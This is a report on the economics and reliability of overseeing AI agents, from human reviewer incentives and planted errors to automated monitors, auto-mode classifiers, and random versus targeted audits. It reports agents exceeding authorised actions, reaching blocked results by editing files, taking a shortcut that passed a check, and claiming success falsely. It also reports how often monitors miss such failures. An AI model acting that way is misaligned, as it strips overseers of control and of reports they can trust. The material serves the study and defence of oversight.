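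Most of the $125 would be an agency rent, which is pay beyond what is needed to compensate the worker for her effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay her a larger rent to keep her working. A $750 fine for each missed error would motivate the invoice clerk at much lower cost, but few people would take a job in which missing one error cost them 250 times the pay for a check.

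Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate accuracy-based rules can slow this growth but not stop it. For a risk-neutral worker, the payment still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). The proof also covers random spot checks, because when the agent is good, a checked invoice is nearly always correct whether or not the clerk read it.

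Slower growth can greatly reduce what the firm pays. Suppose it pays a bonus only when all 200 invoices in a batch are correct. A clerk who checks every invoice earns the bonus 82% of the time, and one who checks none earns it 37% of the time. A bonus of about $1,330 a batch is then enough to make checking worthwhile. Since a clerk who checks everything earns it 82% of the time, the firm pays an average of $5.44 an invoice instead of $749. If the agent improved until it got only 0.05% of invoices wrong, the average would rise to $39.

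Slow failures cause a worse problem, because the firm can't pay the bonus until it knows that all 200 invoices are right. As with the manager's deferred bonus, waiting 18 months would still leave 37% of the errors hidden. The firm could have a second clerk recheck the batch, but it would then have to motivate that clerk too.

### Recruiters with good and bad AI

A field experiment supports the idea that better AI reduces human effort. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters at a recruitment firm reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received AI recommendations about the candidates, and Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's quality.

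In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with a worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, and improved as they learned to work with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so experience does not seem to protect against it.

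The paradox implies that effort falls, but not that accuracy falls too, as it did in the experiment, because a good enough AI could make up for the lost effort. If the invoice clerk stopped checking, a new agent would have to make a fifth as many errors as the old one to keep the number of uncaught errors the same. The experiment predates today's agents, and its AI only recommended candidates, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

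### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that uses "sentinel tasks," a small, random share of items for which the firm already knows the right answer and deliberately makes the AI's output wrong. The firm pays the reviewer for each one she catches.

Suppose the firm plants errors in 5% of the invoices its clerk sees. A careful check then has a 5% × 80%, or 4%, chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of $75 covers the $3 of effort. The clerk can't tell which invoices contain planted errors, so she has to check them all. The expected payment is $3 an invoice, the same as the original price of a check.

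In the general model, the reviewer chooses her effort so that:

planting rate × value of the bonus to her × extra detection from a little more effort = cost of a little more effort

The AI's error rate does not appear in this equation, so the bonus does not have to rise as the agent improves. The table shows the average payment per invoice under each scheme, excluding the cost of planting.

| Share of invoices the agent gets wrong | Bonus for each correct invoice | Bonus for each perfect batch of 200 | Bonus for each planted error caught |
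|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $124 | $3.02 | $3.00 |
| 0.5% | $749 | $5.44 | $3.00 |
| 0.05% | $7,499 | $39.01 | $3.00 |

Planting errors also costs money, because someone has to prepare each one and make sure that the firm doesn't pay the invoice if the clerk misses it. If this costs $20 per planted error, it raises the average cost of checking an invoice by $1, to $4, which is still well below the $9.60 that checking a high-risk invoice saves.

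Planted errors are especially useful for slow failures because the firm learns the same day whether the clerk caught them, rather than waiting for them to surface. With 500 planted errors a month, the firm could also estimate the share she catches to within about 3.5 percentage points.

The evidence for the remedy comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues used data from an American election survey to estimate approval of the candidates' messages, with simulated reviewers correcting an AI's predictions. Their method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same precision, and about 70% less with data on proteins. The method also saves money by choosing which items to send for review, so planted errors may not account for all of the saving. And because the simulated reviewers followed the same equations as the theory, the savings are not evidence of how real clerks would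 behave.

The remedy depends on the reviewer knowing how often errors are planted, believing that the firm will pay, and being unable to recognise a planted error without checking. If she can recognise all of them, she can collect every bonus without checking the other invoices. If she can recognise only some, the remedy costs more. For example, if she thought that an ordinary-looking invoice had only a 1% chance of containing a planted error, the bonus would have to be $375, which would cost the firm an average of $15 an invoice.

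Yin and colleagues suggest that a firm can make planted errors hard to recognise by altering a sound draft in a plausible way, or by reusing genuine mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected. Genuine mistakes look more natural, but the firm has a record only of those that have surfaced. If it relied on them, it would train its clerks to look for errors that surface quickly and would rarely test the clerks on those that surface slowly.

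Bonuses can also have side effects on real people. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces overreliance on AI to incentives, because people with no reason to put effort into checking tend to accept the AI's advice even when their own judgment would be better. Bonuses that adapted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed. They could also lead people to distrust the AI when its advice was clearly better. A clerk who earns $75 for each error she finds might reject sound invoices to be safe, so the firm would need to track her false alarms too.

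### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most of its paid plans would switch to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides whether each action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests behind the switch.

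Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the testers' checks to the classifier's would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

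About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not change with session length. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Habit or fatigue could explain the lower rate, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

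Anthropic also found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts in normal work. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because an invoice clerk who caught 80% of the errors among the high-risk invoices would also approve about 97.6% of the drafts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

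The company had an interest in the result because it was promoting auto mode. The setting was also artificial: the testers were not working on their own code, and approving the dangerous command did nothing. People might pay more attention if they had something to lose. The test also included no measure of how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (The next section covers the classifier's error rates in earlier tests.)

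Some data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The invented firm's check on a high-risk invoice breaks even if the clerk catches 25% of errors. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, each $3 check would prevent only $1.63 of losses. The testers' rate may not apply to the clerk, because comparing an invoice with a draft is a different task from approving commands. But the firm could measure the clerk's rate at little cost by planting errors, which is in effect what Anthropic did when it altered the prompt. Any deployer can test its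 own reviewers this way.

### Overseeing agents in a laboratory

Reviewers may lack more than effort. Yin and colleagues assume that a worker who tries as hard as possible catches every error, but Passi and Singh (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Their study, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code do routine research tasks.

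One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

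An invoice agent might take a similar shortcut by copying last month's account for each supplier without reading the invoice. It would be right most months, so a clerk who compared only the result with the invoice would find nothing wrong until the supplier sold the firm something different. Planted errors would not help much either, unless the firm also planted correct results reached through faulty steps.

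Reading an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

A well-chosen cue can make checking much quicker. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look plausible even when every label is off by one frame of video. This can happen if the agent moves data between a programming language that numbers frames from zero and another that numbers them from one.

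Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight consists of knowledge of what the system can do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. They argue that developers concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. A user who doesn't understand what the agent is doing gains little from being able to pause it, but may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

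The scientists could also reduce the need for checking by specifying the method in advance, but they then had to write longer instructions. In one small experiment, the agent used more computing with the detailed instructions than with the short ones, although it did slightly better. Too much detail would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether the agent could find an acceptable method itself.

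Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The laboratory cases show how errors stay hidden, but they do not test this claim, and the study gives no failure rates or review times. The laboratory's team was also looking for failures as its main job, so an accounts department that checks invoices alongside other work would probably find fewer.

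### Where skilled checkers come from

People usually learn to check work by doing that work themselves, so Catalini and colleagues expect fewer skilled checkers as agents take over junior work. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fall fits the argument, but it doesn't show that fewer people will be able to check work in ten years, because those who do get jobs might learn in other ways.

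Experienced people may also lose skill if they stop practising. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, builds on work by Singh and colleagues to calculate how much of the work people must still do themselves to avoid this. In the model, people learn only from cases that they work through and that the AI gets wrong, and they lose skill in proportion to the share of cases they leave to the AI. Skill holds steady when:

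learning rate × AI failure rate × share worked by people = erosion rate × share left to the AI

Solving for the share worked by people gives the minimum:

minimum share = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + erosion rate)

For auditors, Bauer sets the learning rate at 0.5, the erosion rate at 0.3 and the AI failure rate at 20%, which gives a minimum share of 75%. The minimum is also about 75% for software developers, but it is 92% for radiologists, whose AI fails less often. People need more practice when the AI is more reliable, because they have fewer failures to learn from.

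At the auditors' learning and erosion rates and the invoice agent's 0.5% failure rate, the firm would have to do at least 99% of its invoices by hand to keep its clerks able to check the rest. That would defeat the purpose of buying the agent. The figure is so high because of the assumption that people learn nothing from the cases the AI gets right, but a clerk who works through ordinary invoices presumably learns what a normal one looks like.

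Bauer also considers the case where checking a correct output teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure. The minimum share then drops to 67% for radiologists and 54% for the invoice clerks. Nobody has measured how much people learn from correct outputs, which Bauer calls the most valuable number to estimate. Bauer chose most of the other numbers to have plausible orders of magnitude and did not estimate them from data on skill.

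The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and is in dispute. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Bauer cites, studied doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, other researchers have challenged its causal claim, and it has a published correction.

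Bauer also cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) on reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The experiment measured how much readers relied on the AI at the time, not whether they lost skill, but it suggests that people who check with the AI's answer in front of them may learn less than people who form their own view first.

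Firms could use planted errors for practice as well as motivation. If a planted error teaches a clerk as much as a real one, planting errors in 5% of invoices would lower the minimum share in Bauer's basic formula from 99% to 92%. That is still far too high to be practical, so clerks would also have to learn from ordinary invoices, perhaps by coding some before they see the agent's draft.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a separate model that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skills depend on how they work. A firm that hires fewer juniors may be slow to notice such a loss, because it saves on wages immediately but doesn't need the senior checkers they would have become until years later. It also has limited reason to train checkers, since a clerk who learns to check agents well can take that skill to a competitor.

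## What does automated monitoring cost, and how much does it catch?

An automated monitor doesn't get tired like a human reviewer, and it can read every run, which few firms could afford to have their staff do. But each reading costs money, and published miss rates range from under 1% to over 80%, depending mostly on the kind of failure.

### What a monitor reads, and when

A model-based monitor is an AI model instructed to read an agent's actions and rate how suspicious they are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes such a monitor by its view (the part of the agent's record it reads), its cadence (how often it gives a rating) and its scoring function, which here produces a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The deployer chooses a threshold, and any score that reaches it triggers an alert. A monitor for the invoice agent might give a 2 when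 the agent looks up a supplier and an 8 when it changes the supplier's bank details just before a payment.

An alert can go to a person, stop the run or go back to the agent. Claude Code's auto mode mostly sends alerts back to the agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which costs much less than a person's time.

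A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what it is asked to judge. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated runs. In some runs, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, so the harm emerged gradually. In others, the agent received harmful instructions from an outside source, such as an email. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks in it. Its AUC was 0.96 on gradual harm but 0.52 on outside instructions. When the same model saw the same conversation but judged only the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.95 on gradual harm and 0.985 on outside instructions.

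An alert also has to come at a useful moment. Pramod and colleagues counted a first alert as well timed only if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the point where the harm was complete. When harm emerged gradually, the action-judging monitor caught 94% of harmful runs while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones, but its first alert was well timed in only 43% of the harmful runs. Most of the other first alerts came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. Timing matters less for slow failures. An alert a week after a wrong payment is late, but the invented firm would otherwise wait 18 months.

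### What each reading costs

AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one run as:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written

The number of samples is how many times the monitor scores each step, since averaging several scores reduces noise.

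Suppose processing an invoice produces 20 messages of 500 tokens each, and the monitor writes one 100-token sample per judgement. At invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the cost of monitoring depends heavily on what the monitor sees and how often it runs.

| What the monitor does | Tokens read | Cost per run | Cost if the run is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
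| Reads the whole run once, at the end | 10,000 | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Reads each message once, by itself | 10,000 | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Rereads everything so far after each message | 105,000 | 11.5 cents | 43 cents |

The agent costs 10 cents per invoice, so monitoring adds between about 10% and more than 100% to that cost. This is in line with the earlier estimates of 20% to 100%. Rereading becomes expensive on long runs because its cost grows roughly with the square of the run's length. The table somewhat overstates the difference, since providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read.

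A monitor's reasoning can cost more than its reading. Pramod and colleagues note that asking a monitor to reason step by step multiplies the tokens it writes by 10 to 100. At 100 times the tokens, the monitor that reads each message once would cost about $1 per invoice, or $101,000 a month for the firm, to guard against errors that cause $200,000 of losses.

A smaller model is cheaper and good enough for some failures. In detecting gradual harm, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a model of only 2 billion parameters. In detecting hidden outside instructions, the AUC of the monitor that judges actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest model.

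### A cheap screen before an expensive check

Tiered monitoring uses a cheap model to screen everything and an expensive one to examine only what the screen flags:

average cost = cost of the screen + share flagged × cost of the expensive check

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of automated monitoring. They block attempts to use its models to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but don't look for an agent's mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

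Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced the cost. They began with a classifier that read each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more than the original system. They then put a smaller model in front, which cost a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of the traffic. By the formula, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 43% of the cost of using the larger model on everything. (Newer, better-optimised models also cut the cost threefold.)

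The screen now accounted for 77% of the compute used for monitoring, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals that the guarded model already produces while it writes. The final system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Increasing the 23.7% overhead by half and then dividing by 40 gives an overhead of about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

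An accounts department is unlikely to be able to monitor its agent for 1%. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model from a developer generally doesn't have. Accounting errors are also harder to spot than requests for help with a weapon, which differ from ordinary conversation, because a draft with the wrong supplier looks much like one with the right supplier. A screen that can't tell these drafts apart must either send nearly all of them for a second check, which saves little, or let many errors through without one.

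### Auto mode in two tests

Claude Code's auto mode also has two tiers, and it does look for agents' mistakes. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An invoice agent that confuses two suppliers makes a similar mistake.

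Actions that only read information skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the user's project. For everything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported these results for the version that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

| Test set | Size | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
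|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Simulated leaks of private data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

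With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also included only overeager actions that somebody had noticed, because an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. It therefore excluded unnoticed actions, which are the most like slow failures.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found far more misses. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, for example a request to clean up old branches of code without saying which ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and let through 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

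Part of the difference comes from actions that auto mode does not check. When the usual command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. For this reason, the classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions, and the published rates imply that 51 of those were unauthorised. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions. The actual classifier missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked.

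The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected real actions that had alarmed someone, while Ji and colleagues deliberately made it hard to tell what the user had authorised. Neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use. The independent test suggests the classifier responds to how dangerous an action looks. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it covered a broad group. A payment of an ordinary amount to the wrong supplier would also look harmless.

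Auto mode matters more now than it did during these tests because, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default in interactive sessions on every plan. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that in a later version, file operations that Claude Code already allows inside the working directory still skip the classifier.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 AI models as monitors on a benchmark of 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half sound responses to the same tasks. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). When the monitor had to quote evidence for each accusation, it missed fewer explicit safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

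Instructions to an AI code reviewer involve a similar trade-off. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports the effect of adding one rule to look for what the visible tests did not cover. When the reviewer read each piece of code eight times, the number of defects it caught at least once rose from 33 to 67 out of 110. But the false alarm rate on correct code also rose by about 21 percentage points, failing the study's own product standard.

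Training a monitor on known failures may not help it catch unknown ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on insecure code, and the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero. But the trained model missed 86% of code that exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Even after training on every category of misbehaviour, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar exploits of this kind, compared with 49% before training. A firm that trained a monitor on its own past errors would have a similar problem, because the errors it knows about are mostly the ones that surface quickly.

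A simple statistical detector can catch false successes better than an AI judge. Advani trained one on word patterns in customer-service runs and compared it with the best of several AI judges. When each flagged 10% of the runs in its sample for review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. Advani reports that the detector found four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review. It also took about a millisecond per run, while the judge took about four seconds.

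The judge's precision, the share of its alerts that are real failures, was 58%, and the detector's was 50%. These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's sample and only 7% of the detector's. If they had made up 7% of the judge's sample, its precision would have been about 11%. The detector still requires less review effort after this correction, but at this setting its advantage is closer to fourfold than eightfold.

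The detector depends on the vocabulary of its domain. Its AUC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the AUC recovered to about 0.8. A firm would need to find that many false successes before it could train the detector this way.

The table puts the main results side by side. The false alarm rates for Advani's detector and judge follow from the published precision figures.

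| Monitor | Sample | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, tested by Anthropic | 52 overeager and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |
| 22 models, tested by Yang and colleagues | 3,010 examples | Under 10% to about 70% | Varied widely |
| Action-judging monitor of Pramod and colleagues | About 6,200 runs in the benchmark | 6% on gradual harm, 0.3% on outside instructions | Up to 10% |
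| Advani's detector | Drawn from 9,876 runs | 28% | About 5% |
| Best AI judge in the same study | Drawn from 295 runs | 87% | About 8% |

Each test used different failures, so the rows are not a ranking. Monitors do worse when people or agents try to evade them.

### Why most alerts can be false

The next table shows how far precision falls as failures become rarer. The calculation uses auto mode's March miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and assumes 100,000 runs with one judgement per run.

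| Failures in 100,000 runs | Failures flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 415 | 398 | 51% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

As the agent improves, the number of false alarms hardly changes but there are fewer failures to catch, so precision falls. Precision is also lower if the monitor judges every action separately. With 20 judgements per run and independent false alarms, about 7.7% of sound runs would trigger at least one alert. With 500 failures, precision would drop from 51% to about 5%.

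Benchmarks contain many failures, so a monitor tested on one produces a smaller share of false alarms than it would in a deployment where failures are rarer. Even so, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four settings and found that between 39% and 58% were false. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have discarded both.

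A monitor with low precision can still be worth buying. At the invented firm, a clerk's review of an alert costs $3 and catches 80% of real errors, each of which would cost the firm $400. Reviewing a real error therefore saves $320 on average, so an alert is worth reviewing if its chance of being real is above $3 ÷ $320, or 0.9%. Even with only 10 failures in 100,000 runs, the firm would pay about $1,200 for reviews and prevent about $2,700 of losses. The monitor itself would have to cost less than the difference, about 1.4 cents per run.

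The result changes if alerts are harder to review or the clerk becomes less attentive. If each review required an expert and cost $30, the firm would need a precision above 9.4%. At $3 a review and 2% precision, the clerk would have to catch at least 37% of the real errors she reviews. She may find this difficult when she sees about 50 false alarms for every real error. The human testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

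The same arithmetic can help a firm choose a threshold. If the firm used auto mode's fast filter alone, it would flag 52 more of the 500 errors, but its clerk would have to review about 8,100 more alerts. The extra reviews would cost about $24,300 and prevent $16,600 of losses. They would be worth paying for only if an uncaught error cost more than about $585. A monitor's standard settings may therefore not suit every deployer.

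### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues assume that an AI checker shares many of the agent's blind spots. Advani's results somewhat support this assumption, though they show a slightly different problem. Five judge models from four companies all distinguished false successes from real ones poorly, with no AUC above 0.65, even when given a full description of the correct outcome. They tended to give higher ratings to runs that ended with a confident message. If the agent wrote that it had successfully processed a refund, the judges rated the run as more complete whether or not the refund existed.

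Buying the monitor from a different company would not have solved this, because the same misleading cue fooled all the judges. Anthropic's classifier avoids some of the risk by reading only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic found that adding the agent's explanations and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But hiding the closing message from Advani's best judge raised its AUC only from 0.58 to 0.64.

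An AI judge may also favour work that resembles its own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges this risk, because it used Claude models to grade code reviews that other Claude models had written. The test by Ji and colleagues has a related weakness, since the agent, the classifier and the model that graded the actions were all versions of Claude, though people verified the grades.

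Shared blind spots reduce the value of adding a second monitor. If two monitors each miss a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 20% of the invoice agent's 500 errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of the errors, or 20, get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, or 60. In Advani's data, the detector's and judge's scores had a correlation of 0.41, and combining them raised the AUC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

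Agreement between AI checks can be misleading for the same reason. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examined AI-written tests, some of which wrongly rejected correct code. Generating more tests independently and checking whether they also rejected the code did not reliably identify the wrong tests.

Checking the agent's reports against evidence it did not write avoids much of this problem. Ordinary software can check, at almost no cost, whether an invoice the agent reported as booked is in the ledger. This would catch a false report of a booking but not a payment to the wrong supplier, which would appear in the ledger as a normal entry. To catch that, the firm would need outside evidence, such as a monthly statement from each supplier.

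### Work that no monitor reads

A monitor's miss rate applies only to the work it reads. If a firm's monitor catches 83% of failures in the work it reads but reads only 44% of its agents' work, and failures are equally common in the unread work, it catches about 37% of all failures. That share is lower if the unread work is riskier, as may happen with experiments and internal tools that nobody has connected to the usual controls.

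OpenAI's Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both happened in this kind of work. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by reviewing past runs, and the public timeline doesn't establish whether a monitor checked the run at the time and missed the problem or no monitor covered it. Either way, a firm that monitors only the agents its customers use may leave some of its most capable agents unmonitored.

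Reviewing old runs is a cheap way to find missed errors, provided the firm has kept its logs. At 1 cent a run, the invented firm could have a monitor reread the past 18 months of work, or 1.8 million invoices, for about $19,000. A false alarm rate of 0.4% would add about 7,200 false alerts, which would cost nearly $22,000 to review. If early discovery saved the full $400 per error, the review would pay for itself after finding about 100 of the roughly 9,000 errors that would be hidden if nobody had checked anything. The firm could also repeat the review whenever a newly discovered error gave it something new to look for. Under a 20-day storage limit like Microsoft's, however, most of the old runs would no longer be available.

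## How much of an agent's work should be checked, and how often?

The invented firm can check every invoice, check those most likely to be wrong, or check some at random. The table compares these policies over one month, before discounting. In the last row, the firm checks the high-risk invoices and 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary ones.

| Invoices checked | Cost | Errors caught | Losses prevented | Net gain |
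|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $300,000 | 400 | $160,000 | −$140,000 |
| The 10,000 high-risk ones | $30,000 | 240 | $96,000 | $66,000 |
| A random 10,000 | $30,000 | 40 | $16,000 | −$14,000 |
| The high-risk ones plus 1,000 others at random | $33,000 | 242 | $96,700 | $63,700 |

If the firm wants only to catch errors, it should check an invoice when the chance of an error is above about 0.9%, the same threshold as for reviewing an alert. The number of invoices above that threshold depends on how well the firm can rank them by risk, so no fixed percentage of work is right for every deployer. Suppose half of the high-risk invoices turned out to have an error rate of 5.5% and the other half only 0.5%. Checking the safer half would cost $15,000 and prevent $8,000 of losses, so the firm should stop checking it.

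Checking a random tenth of the invoices loses money, but it lets the firm estimate its overall error rate. If the checks were perfect, the estimate would be 0.5%, give or take 0.14 percentage points. Clerks who catch 80% of errors would find about 0.4%, so the firm would have to adjust that figure upward for the errors they miss. Checking the high-risk invoices gives the firm no information about the other 90,000.

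### Why some checks should be random

A risk score, like a monitor trained on past errors, reflects only the kinds of error the firm already knows about. Suppose an update makes the agent apply the wrong sales tax to 300 ordinary invoices a month from long-standing suppliers. At $400 each, these errors cost $120,000 a month, and checks on high-risk invoices would miss all of them. If the firm also checks 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary invoices a month, it has a 93% chance of catching at least one of these errors in the first month. After subtracting what the firm saves by catching ordinary errors, these random checks cost about $2,300 a month.

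The US Internal Revenue Service uses both random and targeted checks. It examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall, find new kinds of non-compliance, and train the risk score that selects other returns for targeted audits.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and received the results a year later. The table shows how much under-reported tax each method found and how well it estimated the average under-reporting among all taxpayers. Bias is the average error of that estimate over repeated runs, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation across those runs.

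| How returns were chosen | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted under-reporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Random, with higher odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

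Henderson and colleagues favour the method in the last row because government agencies need unbiased estimates. It weights each audited return to offset its odds of selection, which removes the bias but makes any single estimate unreliable. The typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 31% for this method, 19% for pure targeting and 10% for targeting with a tenth of audits chosen at random. A private firm that can tolerate some bias might therefore do better with the simpler mixture of targeted and random audits. The three targeted methods found similar amounts of tax, within the margin of error.

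The study used old tax returns, so taxpayers could not change their behaviour in response to the selection method. Its pool of returns was also small and varied, and Henderson and colleagues warn that pure targeting may explore too little in a larger population.

Random checks of current work also reveal little about kinds of work the agent has yet to do. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that are common in an agent's intended use but rare in existing logs. More logs of the same kind cannot fill these gaps. If the firm had used its agent only for domestic invoices and planned to add foreign ones, it should spend part of its audit budget on testing the agent with foreign invoices.

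### What a clean sample proves

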